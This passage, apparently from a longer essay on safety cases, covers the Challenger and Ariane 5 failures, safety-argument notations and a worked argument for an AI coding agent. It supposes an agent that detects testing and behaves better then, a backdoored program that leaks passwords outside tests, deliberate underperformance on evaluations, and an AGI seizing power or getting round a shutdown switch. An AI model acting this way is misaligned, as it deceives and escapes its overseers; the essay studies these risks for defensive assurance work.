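The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, attacked this reasoning in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to its report. On one earlier flight, the gas had eroded a ring to a depth of one-third of its radius. In an experiment, engineers had to cut a ring to a depth of one full radius before it failed. He wrote that officials concluded from this that the seals had "a safety factor of three".

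Feynman answered with the example of a bridge designed to carry three times its expected load. The extra strength is there for unexpected loads and hidden flaws. If a beam cracks one-third of the way through under the expected load, the bridge does not have a safety factor of three, even though it is still standing, because the beam should not have cracked at all. Similarly, the O-rings were not designed to erode, so any erosion showed that the engineers did not understand the joint. Without that understanding, they had no grounds for ruling out erosion three times as deep on the next flight.

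The factor of three was itself too high, because erosion on the second flight had reached 38% of the ring's radius, which gives a factor of 2.6. Officials also had a mathematical model that predicted the depth of erosion, but it was a curve fitted to data, with no physical theory of how the rubber burned away. Some of the data points lay at twice the depth that the curve gave. Because of this scatter, Feynman concluded that it was reasonable to expect erosion of twice the predicted depth, even before counting the model's other uncertainties.

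The conditions on launch day were also outside the range of the earlier flights. According to the commission's findings, as printed by the Los Angeles Times (1986), the air temperature at launch was 36°F (2°C), 15 Fahrenheit degrees lower than at any earlier launch. Four of the 21 launches at 61°F or above had damaged O-rings, while every colder launch had at least one damaged O-ring.

The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* has two plots of O-ring damage against temperature, one for only the damaged flights and one for all flights. Only the second plot includes the warm launches that left the rings undamaged, so an engineer who looked only at the damaged flights could not see that damage was more common in the cold.

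*Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall centre, recounts that Thiokol's engineers warned officials the night before the launch that low temperatures could freeze the O-rings and cause a disaster. Thiokol at first advised in writing against launching below 53°F, close to the temperature of the coldest earlier launch. In effect, it advised staying within the conditions that the shuttle had already survived. Thiokol's managers then reversed this advice, even though the engineers still objected. According to the Rogers Commission's *The Contributing Cause of The Accident*, the people who made the final decision did not know about this disagreement or the recent history of problems with the joint.

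### What 24 successful flights could show

Feynman found that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Engineers also disagreed with each other. For the main engines alone, engineers at Marshall estimated a failure rate of 1 in 300 and engineers at the engines' manufacturer estimated 1 in 10,000, while NASA's managers estimated 1 in 100,000.

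The shuttle had flown 24 times before Challenger's last launch without losing a crew. At the engineers' estimated failure rate, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is 0.99²⁴, or about 79%. At the managers' rate, it is 99.98%. A clean record was likely at either rate, so it gave almost no reason to prefer the managers' figure.

A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of earlier solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 24. After allowing for the early flights of new designs and for special care in manufacture, Feynman thought a rate slightly below 1 in 100 might be achievable. NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no people. They said that because the shuttle did, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

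He also found that NASA had gradually loosened its standards for the main engines in response to earlier successes. Under the original rule, NASA would approve a part for a given running time only if two samples had lasted twice as long without failing. When cracks appeared in some turbine blades after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds. Inspectors had last found the blades free of cracks at 1,100 seconds, so the cracks might have formed well before the limit. Officials could call this limit safe only by no longer counting a cracked blade as a failure unless it broke.

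The shuttle's flight software was an exception. A separate group tested it as a hostile customer would, and everyone treated any error found in testing as serious. Managers had recently suggested cutting back these tests because they seemed unnecessary so late in the shuttle's history. Feynman opposed this because even a small change to one part of a program can cause errors in another. The Ariane 5 failure later showed that unchanged software can also fail when the rocket changes.

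### When past success counts as evidence

An argument from a track record has two premises:

1. The part has worked on every earlier flight.
2. On the next flight, everything that affects the part will stay within the range of the earlier flights.
3. So the part will probably work on the next flight.

The record is evidence only for the first premise. The second premise was false for horizontal velocity at Ariane and for temperature at NASA. NASA's first premise was also doubtful, since it held only if the seals counted as having worked on flights that burned them.

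Writing down the second premise would probably have saved Ariane 5. The project already had the predicted trajectory, so someone only needed to compare one value with one limit. Writing the premise down might not have saved Challenger, because Thiokol's engineers had stated the problem and their managers overruled them. To stop that launch, NASA would also have needed to presume the shuttle unsafe and make sure the objections reached the people making the decision.

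Applying the second premise also requires knowing which differences between flights affect a part, since no two flights are identical. For a rubber seal, engineers can list temperature and pressure. For the alignment software, they can read the code and see that velocity matters. Nobody has a comparable list for an AI model. Its conditions of use include the wording of every request, the documents it reads and the tools it can operate, and any of these might change its behaviour. The model itself may also change between the test and its use, whereas the Ariane 5 software and the design of the seals stayed the same.

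### The case for theory before aiming

In *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, a dialogue published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky used an imaginary rocket programme to argue that people need a theory before they can hope to control an advanced AI. The dialogue is set in a world with aeroplanes and plans for rockets but without Newton's mechanics or calculus. Beth works at an institute that studies rocket trajectories. Alfonso expects engineers to reach the Moon by pointing a "spaceplane" at it and correcting the course as they go.

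Alfonso's plan assumes that a pilot can steer a rocket the way pilots steered aeroplanes on earlier flights. Aeroplanes steer with fins, which push against air. Beth suspects that fins may stop working once a rocket gets high enough, so a pilot who starts on a bad course will not be able to fix it. She asks Alfonso to sketch the path of even a simplified rocket so that they can examine his assumptions, but he can only say that it goes from the Earth to the Moon.

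Beth's institute is instead working on the easier problem of how fast an ideal cannon would have to fire a ball for it to circle a perfectly round, airless Earth without landing. Nobody plans to travel by cannon, but Beth reasons that anyone who could plot a course to the Moon would find this problem easy, so being unable to solve it shows how little people understand. Similarly, MIRI's researchers worked on mathematical puzzles about idealised reasoners without claiming that real AI systems would resemble them.

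Beth thinks that a plan that works rigorously in a simplified setting might also work in reality, though she does not expect a proof to guarantee a successful launch. She thinks a plan that does not work rigorously even in the simplified setting has roughly no chance. She is asking for an explicit argument, and the Ariane 5 failure supports part of her case. The engineers' claim that the horizontal bias had a large margin was too vague to refute until someone specified a trajectory.

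But Ariane 5 is also evidence against giving theory such priority. Its engineers had all the theory Beth was looking for and could calculate the trajectory accurately, but they lost the rocket because they left that trajectory out of a specification. *An extended rocket alignment analogy* similarly objects that Newton's mechanics was useful for real flights to the Moon, but engineers also had to solve many other problems, many of them at least as hard as the theory.

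It is also hard to say what the missing theory would contribute to a safety argument. *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*, an earlier essay that uses the same analogy, considers what would go wrong with a rocket if nobody developed calculus. Its answer for AI is that the researchers do not have a specific system and a specific catastrophe in mind. That is a reasonable defence of basic research, but someone writing a safety case for a particular model cannot yet point to a premise that the theory would support.

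Finally, the dialogue depends on knowledge that its characters lack. Readers know that Newton's compact theory describes rockets very well, but nobody knows whether a theory like that exists for AI systems whose behaviour comes from training. Beth also claims that anything short of rigorous reasoning is bound to fail. Shah's example of programmers whose unproven code works suggests that this claim is too strong for technology in general. It is more plausible where people cannot tolerate a failed attempt and cannot correct mistakes afterwards.

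### Whether anyone can specify a general AI agent

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, is more sympathetic to engineering practice but doubts that engineers can apply it to AI yet. His *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* responds to Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had urged researchers to adopt the safety practices of other industries. Achiam wanted hundreds of pages describing how an AI should behave in each kind of application and how much error is tolerable.

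Byrnes had worked as a physicist at an engineering firm where colleagues built a sensor for the Parker Solar Probe, a spacecraft that flies through the Sun's outer atmosphere. They could not test the sensor there beforehand, but it worked the first time, so a device can succeed outside the conditions in which it was tested. This is possible because, by Byrnes's account, such teams know exactly what the device must do and in what surroundings, and they have a detailed model of how it works. They compare test measurements with the model's predictions, which can reveal something the model leaves out. Ariane 5's full-flight simulations could not reveal what the model of the inertial units left out, because they used that model in place of the units themselves.

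According to Byrnes, this method fails for artificial general intelligence (AGI) at the first step, which is specifying what the system should do. An engineer can specify how often a sensor must report a quantity and how large the error may be, and a bridge designer can specify how much the deck may sway under a given load and wind. But if someone builds an AGI to found a company and run it for decades, as Jeff Bezos did, nobody can write down what it should do on a given day. In 1994 nobody, including Bezos, could have specified how to run a cloud computing business, because no such business existed. The AGI would be valuable because it could invent things that its makers had not thought of.

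Byrnes still thinks developers need, at a minimum, the practices of high-reliability engineering. An AGI will at some point have its first opportunity to seize power irreversibly, and it has to behave well then without any rehearsal under the same conditions. He suggests that developers might specify the system's motives instead of its actions, but admits he doesn't know how to write such a specification. He also doesn't think gradual progress solves the problem. If people fear that a nuclear bomb could set the atmosphere on fire, he argues, testing one with a tenth of the yield, then one with a fifth, does not make the full-sized bomb safe. NASA had made a similar mistake when it treated shallow erosion as evidence that deeper erosion would be safe.

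### Specifying a bounded use

Several people who commented on Byrnes's essay, some of whom had built highly reliable systems, replied that engineers can gain a lot even if they specify far less than everything an agent should do. One suggested keeping very capable AI to bounded tasks, such as proving theorems that a computer can check or writing software inside a sealed environment. Another proposed engineering the AI's surroundings, for example by adding a switch that cuts the power to a data centre. Such a switch is simple enough to specify and test like any other equipment, even if nobody can predict what the AI will do.

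Another commenter cited the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's methods, in which engineers specify the outcomes they must prevent and the system states in which those outcomes could occur. If lightning must never strike a machine, for example, they have to keep the machine indoors during thunderstorms. They don't need to specify anything else the machine does.

Byrnes had anticipated a version of this, in which developers give the AI a list of prohibitions such as "don't break the law". He argued that a capable AI following the letter of the list would find loopholes. If it reliably followed the spirit, the list could be as short as "don't do bad things", but nobody knows how to build such an AI. This objection is strong against rules that the AI has to interpret and obey, but weaker against a locked door or a power switch, which doesn't depend on the AI's interpretation. The safety argument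 must then assume that the AI cannot get round the door or switch, and this assumption becomes harder to defend as the AI becomes more capable.

Byrnes replied that the proposal for narrow uses is like a plan for reliable cars that covers only driving at under 10 kilometres per hour on a warm, dry indoor track. He accepted that developers might get a language model to perform a specific task correctly 99.99% of the time in a specific situation, but he doubted that this reliability would carry over to unusual situations. He also expected enormous commercial pressure to use AI in those situations.

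The commenters are right about what engineers can specify today, but Byrnes doubts whether people will keep to it. Ariane 4's inertial unit was a good product for the limited use it was designed for. Its specification did not state the design's limits, though, and nothing stopped the project from putting the unit on a faster rocket. A developer who argues that an AI system is safe for one use therefore also needs a premise, backed by evidence, about what will prevent people from using it for another.

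## Writing the argument down, step by step

An author is less likely to leave out a premise if the argument is written in a fixed order. This order has seven steps:

1. Fix the operating context, meaning the users, tasks, tools, permissions and surroundings the argument is about.
2. State a top claim that could turn out to be false.
3. List the hazards, which are the possible sources of harm.
4. Split the top claim into smaller claims.
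5. Attach evidence to the smallest claims.
6. Write down why each piece of evidence supports its claim.
7. Record each assumption, with the name of the person responsible for it.

Safety engineers also have more detailed procedures. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) includes a six-step method by Tim Kelly. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes eight steps that engineers follow for critical systems such as aircraft flight controls.

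Suppose a software company wants an AI coding agent, a model that writes and runs programs by itself, to do 10,000 tasks a year. This example is small enough to write out in full.

### Context, claim and hazards

Judging by the record of aviation, the first three steps, which come before the tests, seem to deserve the most care. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to check that the system met its safety requirements. They trace the failures to requirements that did not deal with every hazard. Before the fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, the engineers had not dealt with the danger of a fault in a single sensor, which measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

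For the coding agent, the author writes that employees submit the tasks and that the agent may change code in the company's repositories and run it on test machines. It may not touch the services that customers use or send anything outside the company. Without this step, the word "unauthorised" in the top claim would have no meaning. The context also determines which hazards exist. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that this is why the American aviation regulator certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers but not software separately. The developer of a general-purpose model usually doesn't know where people will use it, so much of this work falls to whoever builds each application.

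"The agent is safe" is a poor top claim because its supporters could call almost any accident acceptable. A better one is that the expected number of serious unauthorised actions is at most one a year. "Expected" means the average over many such years, so two incidents in one year would not disprove the claim, but twenty would leave little doubt that it was false.

A claim with a number isn't always the best choice. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) chose the claim that a model poses no "unacceptable" cyber risk, and they left out a figure because they thought it would suggest more rigour than anyone could yet deliver. That is a fair reason when the harm is too rare or unfamiliar to measure. The coding agent's company has less excuse for a vague claim, because it can count failures in tests.

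The author then lists three hazards: the agent destroys data it was not asked to change, sends code or passwords outside the company, or disrupts a service that customers are using. A "serious unauthorised action" is any of these done without permission. If the author forgot the second hazard, the testers would not count a leaked password as a failure, and the agent could leak passwords and still pass every test.

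### Sub-claims, evidence and reasons

The top claim splits into two smaller ones: that the agent will do at most 10,000 tasks a year, and that it will take a serious unauthorised action on at most 1 task in 10,000. Multiplying these two figures gives the limit of one such action a year. An author who skips this step may offer the test results as direct support for the top claim, without noticing that the claim also depends on how many tasks employees submit.

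The claim about the failure rate needs evidence, and the company has a report of 30,000 test tasks with no serious unauthorised action. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) work through a similar case based on the random testing used for some nuclear systems. They notice that almost any system will eventually pass N tests if the testers ignore the failures, so they change "passed N tests" to N failure-free tests in succession, with no other failures. The safety argument for the coding agent should be equally precise, in case somebody abandoned a bad run and started again.

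Evidence is also worth little if it would have looked the same had the claim been false. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend comparing the probability of the evidence e if the claim c is true with its probability if c is false. One measure they favour, by Kemeny and Oppenheim, is

**[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]**

This measure is close to 1 for strong evidence, close to 0 for weak evidence and negative for evidence against the claim. Suppose a program judges whether a system has passed its tests, and the evidence that the program works is that it did well on the system's previous version. If some requirements have changed since then, this evidence is equally likely whether or not the program can judge the new requirements, so the measure is zero. Bloomfield and Rushby don't usually recommend putting numbers into the formula, and think asking the question informally already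 helps.

The sixth step is to write down why the test report supports the claim about real tasks. The reason is a statistical rule for test runs with no failures, which applies only if the test tasks match the real ones and failures are independent. If the author leaves out this reason, reviewers may debate whether 30,000 tests are enough without asking whether the tests represent real tasks.

These two conditions are the author's assumptions, and each needs an owner who will watch for signs that it has become false. Feakins and colleagues describe a similar role in safety engineering, the "risk owner", who decides whether to accept a remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. An owner might have checked the assumption that destroyed Ariane 5. A written record also helps later reviewers. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard form for recording doubts about a safety case, with a field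 for the assumptions behind each judgement, so that reviewers can reopen the judgement if circumstances change.

### The coding-agent argument in full

1. The agent will do at most 10,000 tasks a year in the stated operating context. (Evidence: the company's system stops accepting tasks at that number.)
2. The agent did 30,000 test tasks in succession, and the testers recorded no serious unauthorised action. (Evidence: the test report, which covers every run.)
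3. The test tasks match the real ones. (Assumption. Owner: the manager who decides which tasks the agent gets.)
4. Failures are independent, so a failure on one task does not change the chance of a failure on another. (Assumption. Owner: the company's statistician.)
5. If failures are independent and none occurs in 30,000 tasks, then with 95% confidence the failure rate on tasks of that kind is at most 1 in 10,000. (Reason: a standard statistical rule.)
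6. So, with 95% confidence, the agent's failure rate on tasks like the test tasks is at most 1 in 10,000. (From 2, 4 and 5.)
7. So, with 95% confidence, its failure rate on real tasks is at most 1 in 10,000. (From 3 and 6.)
8. So, with 95% confidence, the expected number of serious unauthorised actions is at most one a year. (From 1 and 7.)

Someone who doubts the conclusion can now point to the line they doubt. For example, a manager who knows that employees give the agent much harder tasks than the testers did can object to line 3 without knowing any statistics.

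### Two notations

An argument with hundreds of lines is easier to check as a diagram. The two main notations, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) and Claims–Arguments–Evidence (CAE), record much the same information but put assumptions in different places.

Researchers at the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the 1990s. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this notation. A *goal* in GSN is a claim, a *strategy* explains how smaller goals support a larger one, and a *solution* refers to an item of evidence. GSN has separate symbols for context, justifications and assumptions. The writer of a safety case attaches an assumption to the side of a goal or strategy, with nothing beneath it.

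CAE has only three main symbols, and Goemans and colleagues chose it because they thought newcomers would find it easier to read. An *argument* in CAE is one box in the diagram that explains how the items below it support the claim above. CAE has no symbol for assumptions, so the person drawing the diagram writes each one as a *side-claim*, an ordinary claim attached to the side of an argument box.

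| Part of the coding-agent argument | In GSN | In CAE |
|---|---|---|
| At most one expected serious unauthorised action a year | Goal | Claim |
| The agent's tasks, tools and permissions | Context | Part of the wording of the claims |
| The step from clean tests to a failure rate | Strategy | Argument |
| The statistical rule | Justification | Side-claim, or text explaining the argument |
| The test report | Solution | Evidence |
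| Test tasks match real ones | Assumption beside the strategy | Side-claim without evidence |

If someone doubts an assumption in CAE, the author can put evidence directly under the side-claim. In GSN, the author has to replace the assumption with a goal first, because Adelard, a company that makes software for drawing these diagrams, defines an assumption as having no support in the argument. Declared assumptions are easier to find in GSN because they have their own symbol, while a reader of a CAE diagram has to check which side-claims have nothing underneath. Neither notation has a symbol for an assumption's owner, so the author has to list owners separately.

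### What Assurance 2.0 adds

A diagram in either notation can look complete even if its steps are weak. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed Assurance 2.0, a stricter way to build and examine these arguments. They want each step to be "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary". In a deductive step, if the claims below are true, the claim above must be true.

They illustrate this with a claim that a test process is sound. Three smaller claims support it: the means of judging the results is sound, the test procedure is sound, and the testers tested the actual software. These claims make it likely that the process is sound but don't guarantee it, because something else might have gone wrong. Adding a side-claim that there are no other threats to the process makes the step deductive. The side-claim needs its own evidence, such as a systematic search for other ways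 the testing could fail.

An author may not have that evidence yet, especially early in a project. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest filling the gap with a side-claim that reads "something missing here". Work can then continue, with the unsupported side-claim as a reminder that the step is incomplete.

Assurance 2.0 also limits authors to five kinds of step, which Bloomfield and Rushby call building blocks. The coding-agent argument uses four of them:

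- Concretion makes a vague claim exact, as when the author replaced "safe" with a limit of one action a year.
- Evidence incorporation turns a document into a claim about what it shows, as in line 2.
- Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about another, as in the step from test tasks to real tasks.
- Calculation works out one quantity from others, as in line 8.

The fifth, decomposition, splits a claim into parts. The author could have used it to argue about each of the three hazards separately.

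In their first draft of the nuclear case, Bloomfield and Rushby go straight from the test report to a claim about reliability. They then split this step in two because it mixes what the report establishes with what those facts mean. The first step supports only a "measured claim", that the system passed its tests. The second derives a "useful claim" about reliability from it, with a side-claim that the statistical model is valid and correctly applied. The coding-agent argument already makes this split, but not every step passes the deductive test. Line 2 is about actions the testers recorded and line 5 is about actions that occurred, so line 6 does not strictly follow.

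The drawback of this kind of rigour is that every side-claim is another statement that might be false. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied Assurance 2.0 to a fragment of an AI safety case with only seven components. To have 95% confidence in the fragment's main claim, they needed 99.3% confidence in each component, which they thought would be very hard to achieve. The less detailed version of the argument was no safer, since it depended on the same things without listing them.

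The method is also not yet common. Barrett and colleagues report on interviews with 19 practitioners about how they gain confidence in safety cases, and at most two named Assurance 2.0. Barrett and colleagues also warn that the method cannot rule out every bad argument. An author can still use a key word in two senses, so that a step looks valid when it isn't.

### A published template and its missing step

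The template by Goemans and colleagues applies CAE to a frontier model. Like the six-premise example by Clymer and colleagues, it is an inability argument. It dates from 2024, when developers relied largely on such arguments. Buhl and colleagues expected inability arguments to be a useful starting point but doubted that they would remain the main focus of safety cases in the long run.

The template's main claim is that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues split this into one claim about conventional cyberattacks and another about novel ones. For conventional attacks, they list ways in which someone might use the model. In one, the model helps a technical non-expert find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as effectively as a "cybersecurity apprentice" could. The testers can't try this on a real power station, so they use exercises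 in which the model must find a string of characters hidden in a computer system. Argument boxes connect the main claim to the test results. Two of the side-claims are that the exercises are a good stand-in for the real task and that the testers brought out the model's full ability.

Goemans and colleagues explicitly leave a few side-claims without evidence. One is that conventional and novel attacks together cover all possible attacks, which is true by definition. Another is that a test can understate a model's ability for only two main reasons: the testers did not try hard enough, or the model deliberately did badly. The second claim could be false, so it needs support. An author should therefore note whether an unsupported side-claim is true by definition or has simply not been checked.

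The part about novel attacks is much shorter. Its claim that the system "poses no risk of novel cyberattacks" rests directly on three kinds of evidence. The developer monitors for new kinds of attack, has a procedure for revising the safety case if one appears, and has an emergency procedure for taking the system offline. Feakins and colleagues criticise this claim for having evidence beneath it but no argument.

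Their criticism is correct. To fill in the missing box, an author would have to explain how monitoring and a shutdown procedure show that there is no risk. They don't, because they could only limit the harm after an attack had begun. They are also safeguards, and an inability argument is supposed to work without safeguards. Writing out the reason would have shown that the claim was too strong and that this part of the case needed a different kind of argument. Goemans and colleagues do acknowledge that a novel attack might do its damage before anyone responds, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

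Evidence can sit directly under a claim if a reader can see why it supports the claim, which isn't the case for "poses no risk". Feakins and colleagues give a GSN example about a model that might help with weapons of mass destruction or might only pretend to share its developers' aims. They argue for controls during development, at deployment and afterwards, and the lowest goals in their diagram rest directly on evidence. Adelard similarly lets GSN authors link a goal directly to the goal that supports it if the approach is straightforward or the audience understands it well.

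Barrett and colleagues had supplied the missing steps about a year before this criticism appeared. Their version, which uses hypothetical figures, rests on two main claims. The first is that the developer would detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within 7 days. The second is that an attack with AI help would not cause more than $1 billion of harm in that time, because no earlier novel attack had done so in the 7 days after its detection. Together these claims support a limit on the damage, which is a weaker conclusion than "no risk" but much easier to defend.

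Adding the steps also exposed assumptions missing from the original diagram. The 7-day figure depends on a side-claim that the developer's staff will detect the attack, revise the safety case and shut down the model with no delay in between. The evidence for the shutdown is a successful test of the emergency procedure, so it depends on another side-claim, that the test was realistic. Barrett and colleagues raise the objection that staff might not follow the procedure under pressure. They do not claim that the expanded argument is strong, and they note that it considers only financial harm.

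More recent templates cover a wider range of AI systems. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, define an argument as a rule connecting what people know or assume to the claim in question. They offer reusable patterns for four situations that are common with AI:

- testers discover a model's abilities only after training;
- there are no agreed right answers to test against, so the author argues that the system is no worse than an existing one;
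- the model keeps changing;
- the decision depends on whether a risk stays below a threshold.

The approach is tried out on an AI system that evaluates bids for government contracts. Such a system often runs on another company's model, which that company may update without notice. Whoever writes the safety argument therefore cannot assume that the model they test today will still be evaluating bids next month.

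## Finding the assumptions nobody wrote down

The coding-agent argument has two declared assumptions, that the test tasks match the real ones and that failures are independent. It also depends on at least three others that appear on none of its eight lines. An author can find these by searching deliberately, but every search method misses some assumptions, so it helps to use more than one.

### Making each step valid

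Reviewers can find unstated assumptions by checking the argument one step at a time. For each step, they describe how its conclusion could be false even if everything it relies on were true. They then write down the premise that would rule this out.

Line 6 of the coding-agent argument fails this check because the testers may not have recorded every failure. Their report could be accurate even if the agent had copied passwords to an outside server in forty test runs and nobody noticed. Testers can't read 30,000 logs, so suppose they use a checker, a program that searches each log for serious unauthorised actions. The missing premise is that the checker detects every such action.

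A missing premise should be a specific claim. "If lines 2, 4 and 5 are true, so is line 6" would also make the step valid, but it only restates the step. A claim about the checker gives someone something particular to investigate.

The same exercise exposes words that change meaning partway through an argument. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) discusses an argument that a newly installed electric light is OK because its bulb, switch and wiring are OK. In the lower lines, "OK" means working now, but whoever ordered the light also expects it to work next month. Similarly, "the agent" in line 2 of the coding-agent argument is the one the testers ran, but in line 7 it is whatever employees will be using later in the year.

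This method needs only the text of the argument and some patience, but it doesn't reveal false premises.

### Supposing the claim is false

A *defeater* is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of inference. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2013), in *Eliminative Induction*, illustrate the three kinds with the argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird:

- A *rebutting* defeater is a counterexample to the claim: Tweety is a penguin.
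- An *undermining* defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence: Tweety is actually a bat.
- An *undercutting* defeater is a condition under which the inference fails: Tweety's species can fly, but Tweety is too young.

The author of a safety argument can search for defeaters by asking how each claim, piece of evidence and inference could be wrong. Goodenough and colleagues find it helpful to list the doubts before trying to answer them. Their method is called *eliminative argumentation*, because confidence in a claim grows as the author eliminates reasons to doubt it. On this view, a successful test supports a claim only once someone has identified which doubt it removes. The method goes back to Francis Bacon, who proposed in 1620 that people could establish a scientific theory by refuting every reason it might be false.

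Their main example is a medical device with a keypad. The claim is that the markings on the keys are unambiguous, and the evidence is a design review that found no ambiguities and logs with no user errors. They raise six doubts about this evidence, and three have close counterparts for the coding agent.

| Doubt about the keypad | Doubt about the coding agent |
|---|---|
| The logs of user errors are inaccurate | The checker missed some serious actions |
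| The design that experts reviewed is not the current design | The model, tools or permissions have changed since the tests |
| The conditions of use were not typical | The test tasks don't match the real ones |

A list of doubts from another field is therefore a good place to start, but it can leave out what is new about an AI system. Suppose that line 7 is false and the agent fails on more than 1 real task in 10,000, even though the checker missed nothing and the test tasks match the real ones. One explanation is that the agent can tell when it is being tested and behaves better then, which a keypad can't do. It might recognize a test from the machines' names, for example, or from the lack of customer traffic. The manager who owns line 3 wouldn't find this problem by comparing tasks, since the tasks could be identical. So the argument also needs the premise that the agent behaves the same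 whether or not it can tell that it is being tested.

*Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases* (Viger, Joyce and colleagues, 2025) measured how well engineers search for defeaters in a large system at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The system must safely divert the Large Hadron Collider's particle beams if they become unstable. One beam has as much energy as an aircraft carrier moving at 12 knots. The researchers wrote a safety argument for the system from public documents, which took about 92 working days. Of the 506 boxes, or *nodes*, in the argument's diagram, 105 are defeaters and only one is a declared assumption, so a reader looking for weak points would learn far more from the defeaters.

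Three senior CERN experts then reviewed the argument. They confirmed all 102 defeaters that the team had judged relevant, including ten that the public documents did not cover in detail. They also identified six more: two that the team had dismissed as irrelevant, three that it had written as claims instead of doubts, and one that it had missed. By this count, the team found 102 of 108 relevant defeaters, or 94%. That is impressive, but the collider had been running for years and its documents were good. Viger and colleagues expect lower figures for less mature systems.

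The method depends on the searcher's imagination and can produce doubts too vague to use. *Defeater Cards* reports that several defeaters in the literature amount to "Unless it doesn't work." A useful defeater describes how the failure would happen.

### Walking through the interactions

Some assumptions concern people and equipment left out of the argument, so they are hard to find by reading it. Chemical engineers developed the *hazard and operability study*, or HAZOP, to search a plant's design for such problems. A team goes through the design one section at a time and combines each quantity, such as flow or temperature, with guide words like "no", "more", "reverse", "late" and "other than". For a cooling pipe, the team might combine "no" with "flow" and ask what could stop the water, what would happen next and what would prevent harm.

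The guide words work for the coding agent too. "Late" suggests that the agent might schedule a job to delete data after the checker has finished reading the log. "Other than" suggests that employees might be using a different version of the model than the testers ran.

Nancy Leveson's *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA) concentrates on who controls what. It has four steps:

1. List the losses to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them.
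2. Draw the people and machines that control the system, with the commands they give and the information they get back.
3. For each command, ask whether harm could follow from giving it, from not giving it, from giving it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or from stopping it too soon or continuing it too long.
4. Work out how each of these could come about, including what a controller might wrongly believe.

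For the coding agent, one of the controllers is the engineer who grants permissions. The engineer might let the agent change a customer-facing service so it can finish an urgent repair. If nobody withdraws the permission afterward, the agent keeps it. The engineer may believe that the test report still covers the agent, although the testers never ran the agent with this access. No component has failed, but the test result no longer applies. The argument assumed that the agent's permissions would not change.

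Interactions matter even when every part works properly. Bloomfield and colleagues consider a system with two redundant units, either of which can keep it safe alone. The safety argument has to cover each unit working alone and both working together, because they might interfere with each other. At CERN, four engineers wrote separate branches of the argument and met to look for connections between them. One branch included the claim that certain absorbers would safely stop the beam. This was true only if the beam had its normal density, which a different part of the system monitored. The engineers found six such connections, all while dealing with defeaters.

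HAZOP and STPA both miss whatever lies outside the diagram. Bloomfield and Rushby warn against drawing the boundary round only the equipment, or in AI round only the algorithm, and leaving out the people and organisations that deliver the service. They also put the way a company distributes updates inside the boundary, citing CrowdStrike, a security company whose faulty update crashed computers around the world in 2024. The team also has to repeat the analysis after each repair, since a repair can add hazards. For example, if engineers put a fire suppression system in an aircraft's electronics bay, they must then consider what happens if that system fails.

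### Listing the differences

Another method is to describe the last system that worked in one column and the new system in another, then check each difference to see which line of the argument depends on it not mattering. This comparison would have made it hard to overlook that Ariane 5's trajectory differed from Ariane 4's.

For the coding agent, the last system that worked is the version that was tested. By the time employees use the agent, the supplier may have updated the model, someone may have connected the agent to the company's email, and an engineer may have given it new permissions. These differences, together with the engineer's late-night repair, reveal the third hidden assumption, which is that the model, tools and permissions stay the same after the tests.

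Comparing the agent with the employees who used to do the same work can also reveal unwritten assumptions. A rule that a colleague must approve every change may have worked well when a programmer made five changes a day. If the agent makes five hundred, the colleague may start approving them without reading them.

Comparing the new system with the old one is probably the quickest of the methods and requires the least imagination. It misses faults that both systems share, like the faulty booster joint that every shuttle flight before Challenger had survived. It also misses differences nobody knows about, such as an update that a supplier doesn't announce.

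### Rewarding someone for breaking the argument

The author has usually spent months on the safety argument and wants it to succeed. A company can give the argument to an outsider and pay for each serious fault the outsider finds. The outsider needs access to the evidence as well as the argument, and someone other than the author should decide which faults count.

This person could try to invent a system that satisfies every written premise and is still dangerous. For the coding agent, it could be a program that does every task perfectly if the machine's name contains "test", and otherwise emails the company's passwords to a stranger. It would pass all 30,000 tests even if the checker were perfect and the real tasks matched the test tasks exactly. Even if nobody believes the agent works like this, the example shows that the written argument doesn't rule it out, so the author can't easily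 dismiss the doubt as far-fetched.

An outsider can catch things that everyone on the project takes for granted, but may miss things that only people on the project know. If the company pays the outsider for every doubt, it will get many trivial ones. The argument's authors, meanwhile, may record doubts that are easy to answer and leave out the serious ones, which *Defeater Cards* calls "defeater hacking." The company should therefore pay only for doubts that lead to a change in the argument or the system, and it should let the outsider choose where to look.

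### The repaired argument

The searches add three lines to the original eight:

9. The checker notices every serious unauthorised action in the tests. (Assumption. Owner: the head of the test team.)
10. The agent behaves the same when it can tell that it is being tested. (Assumption. Owner: the researcher who studies the model's behaviour.)
11. The model, tools and permissions stay unchanged after the tests. (Assumption. Owner: the engineer who controls the agent's settings.)

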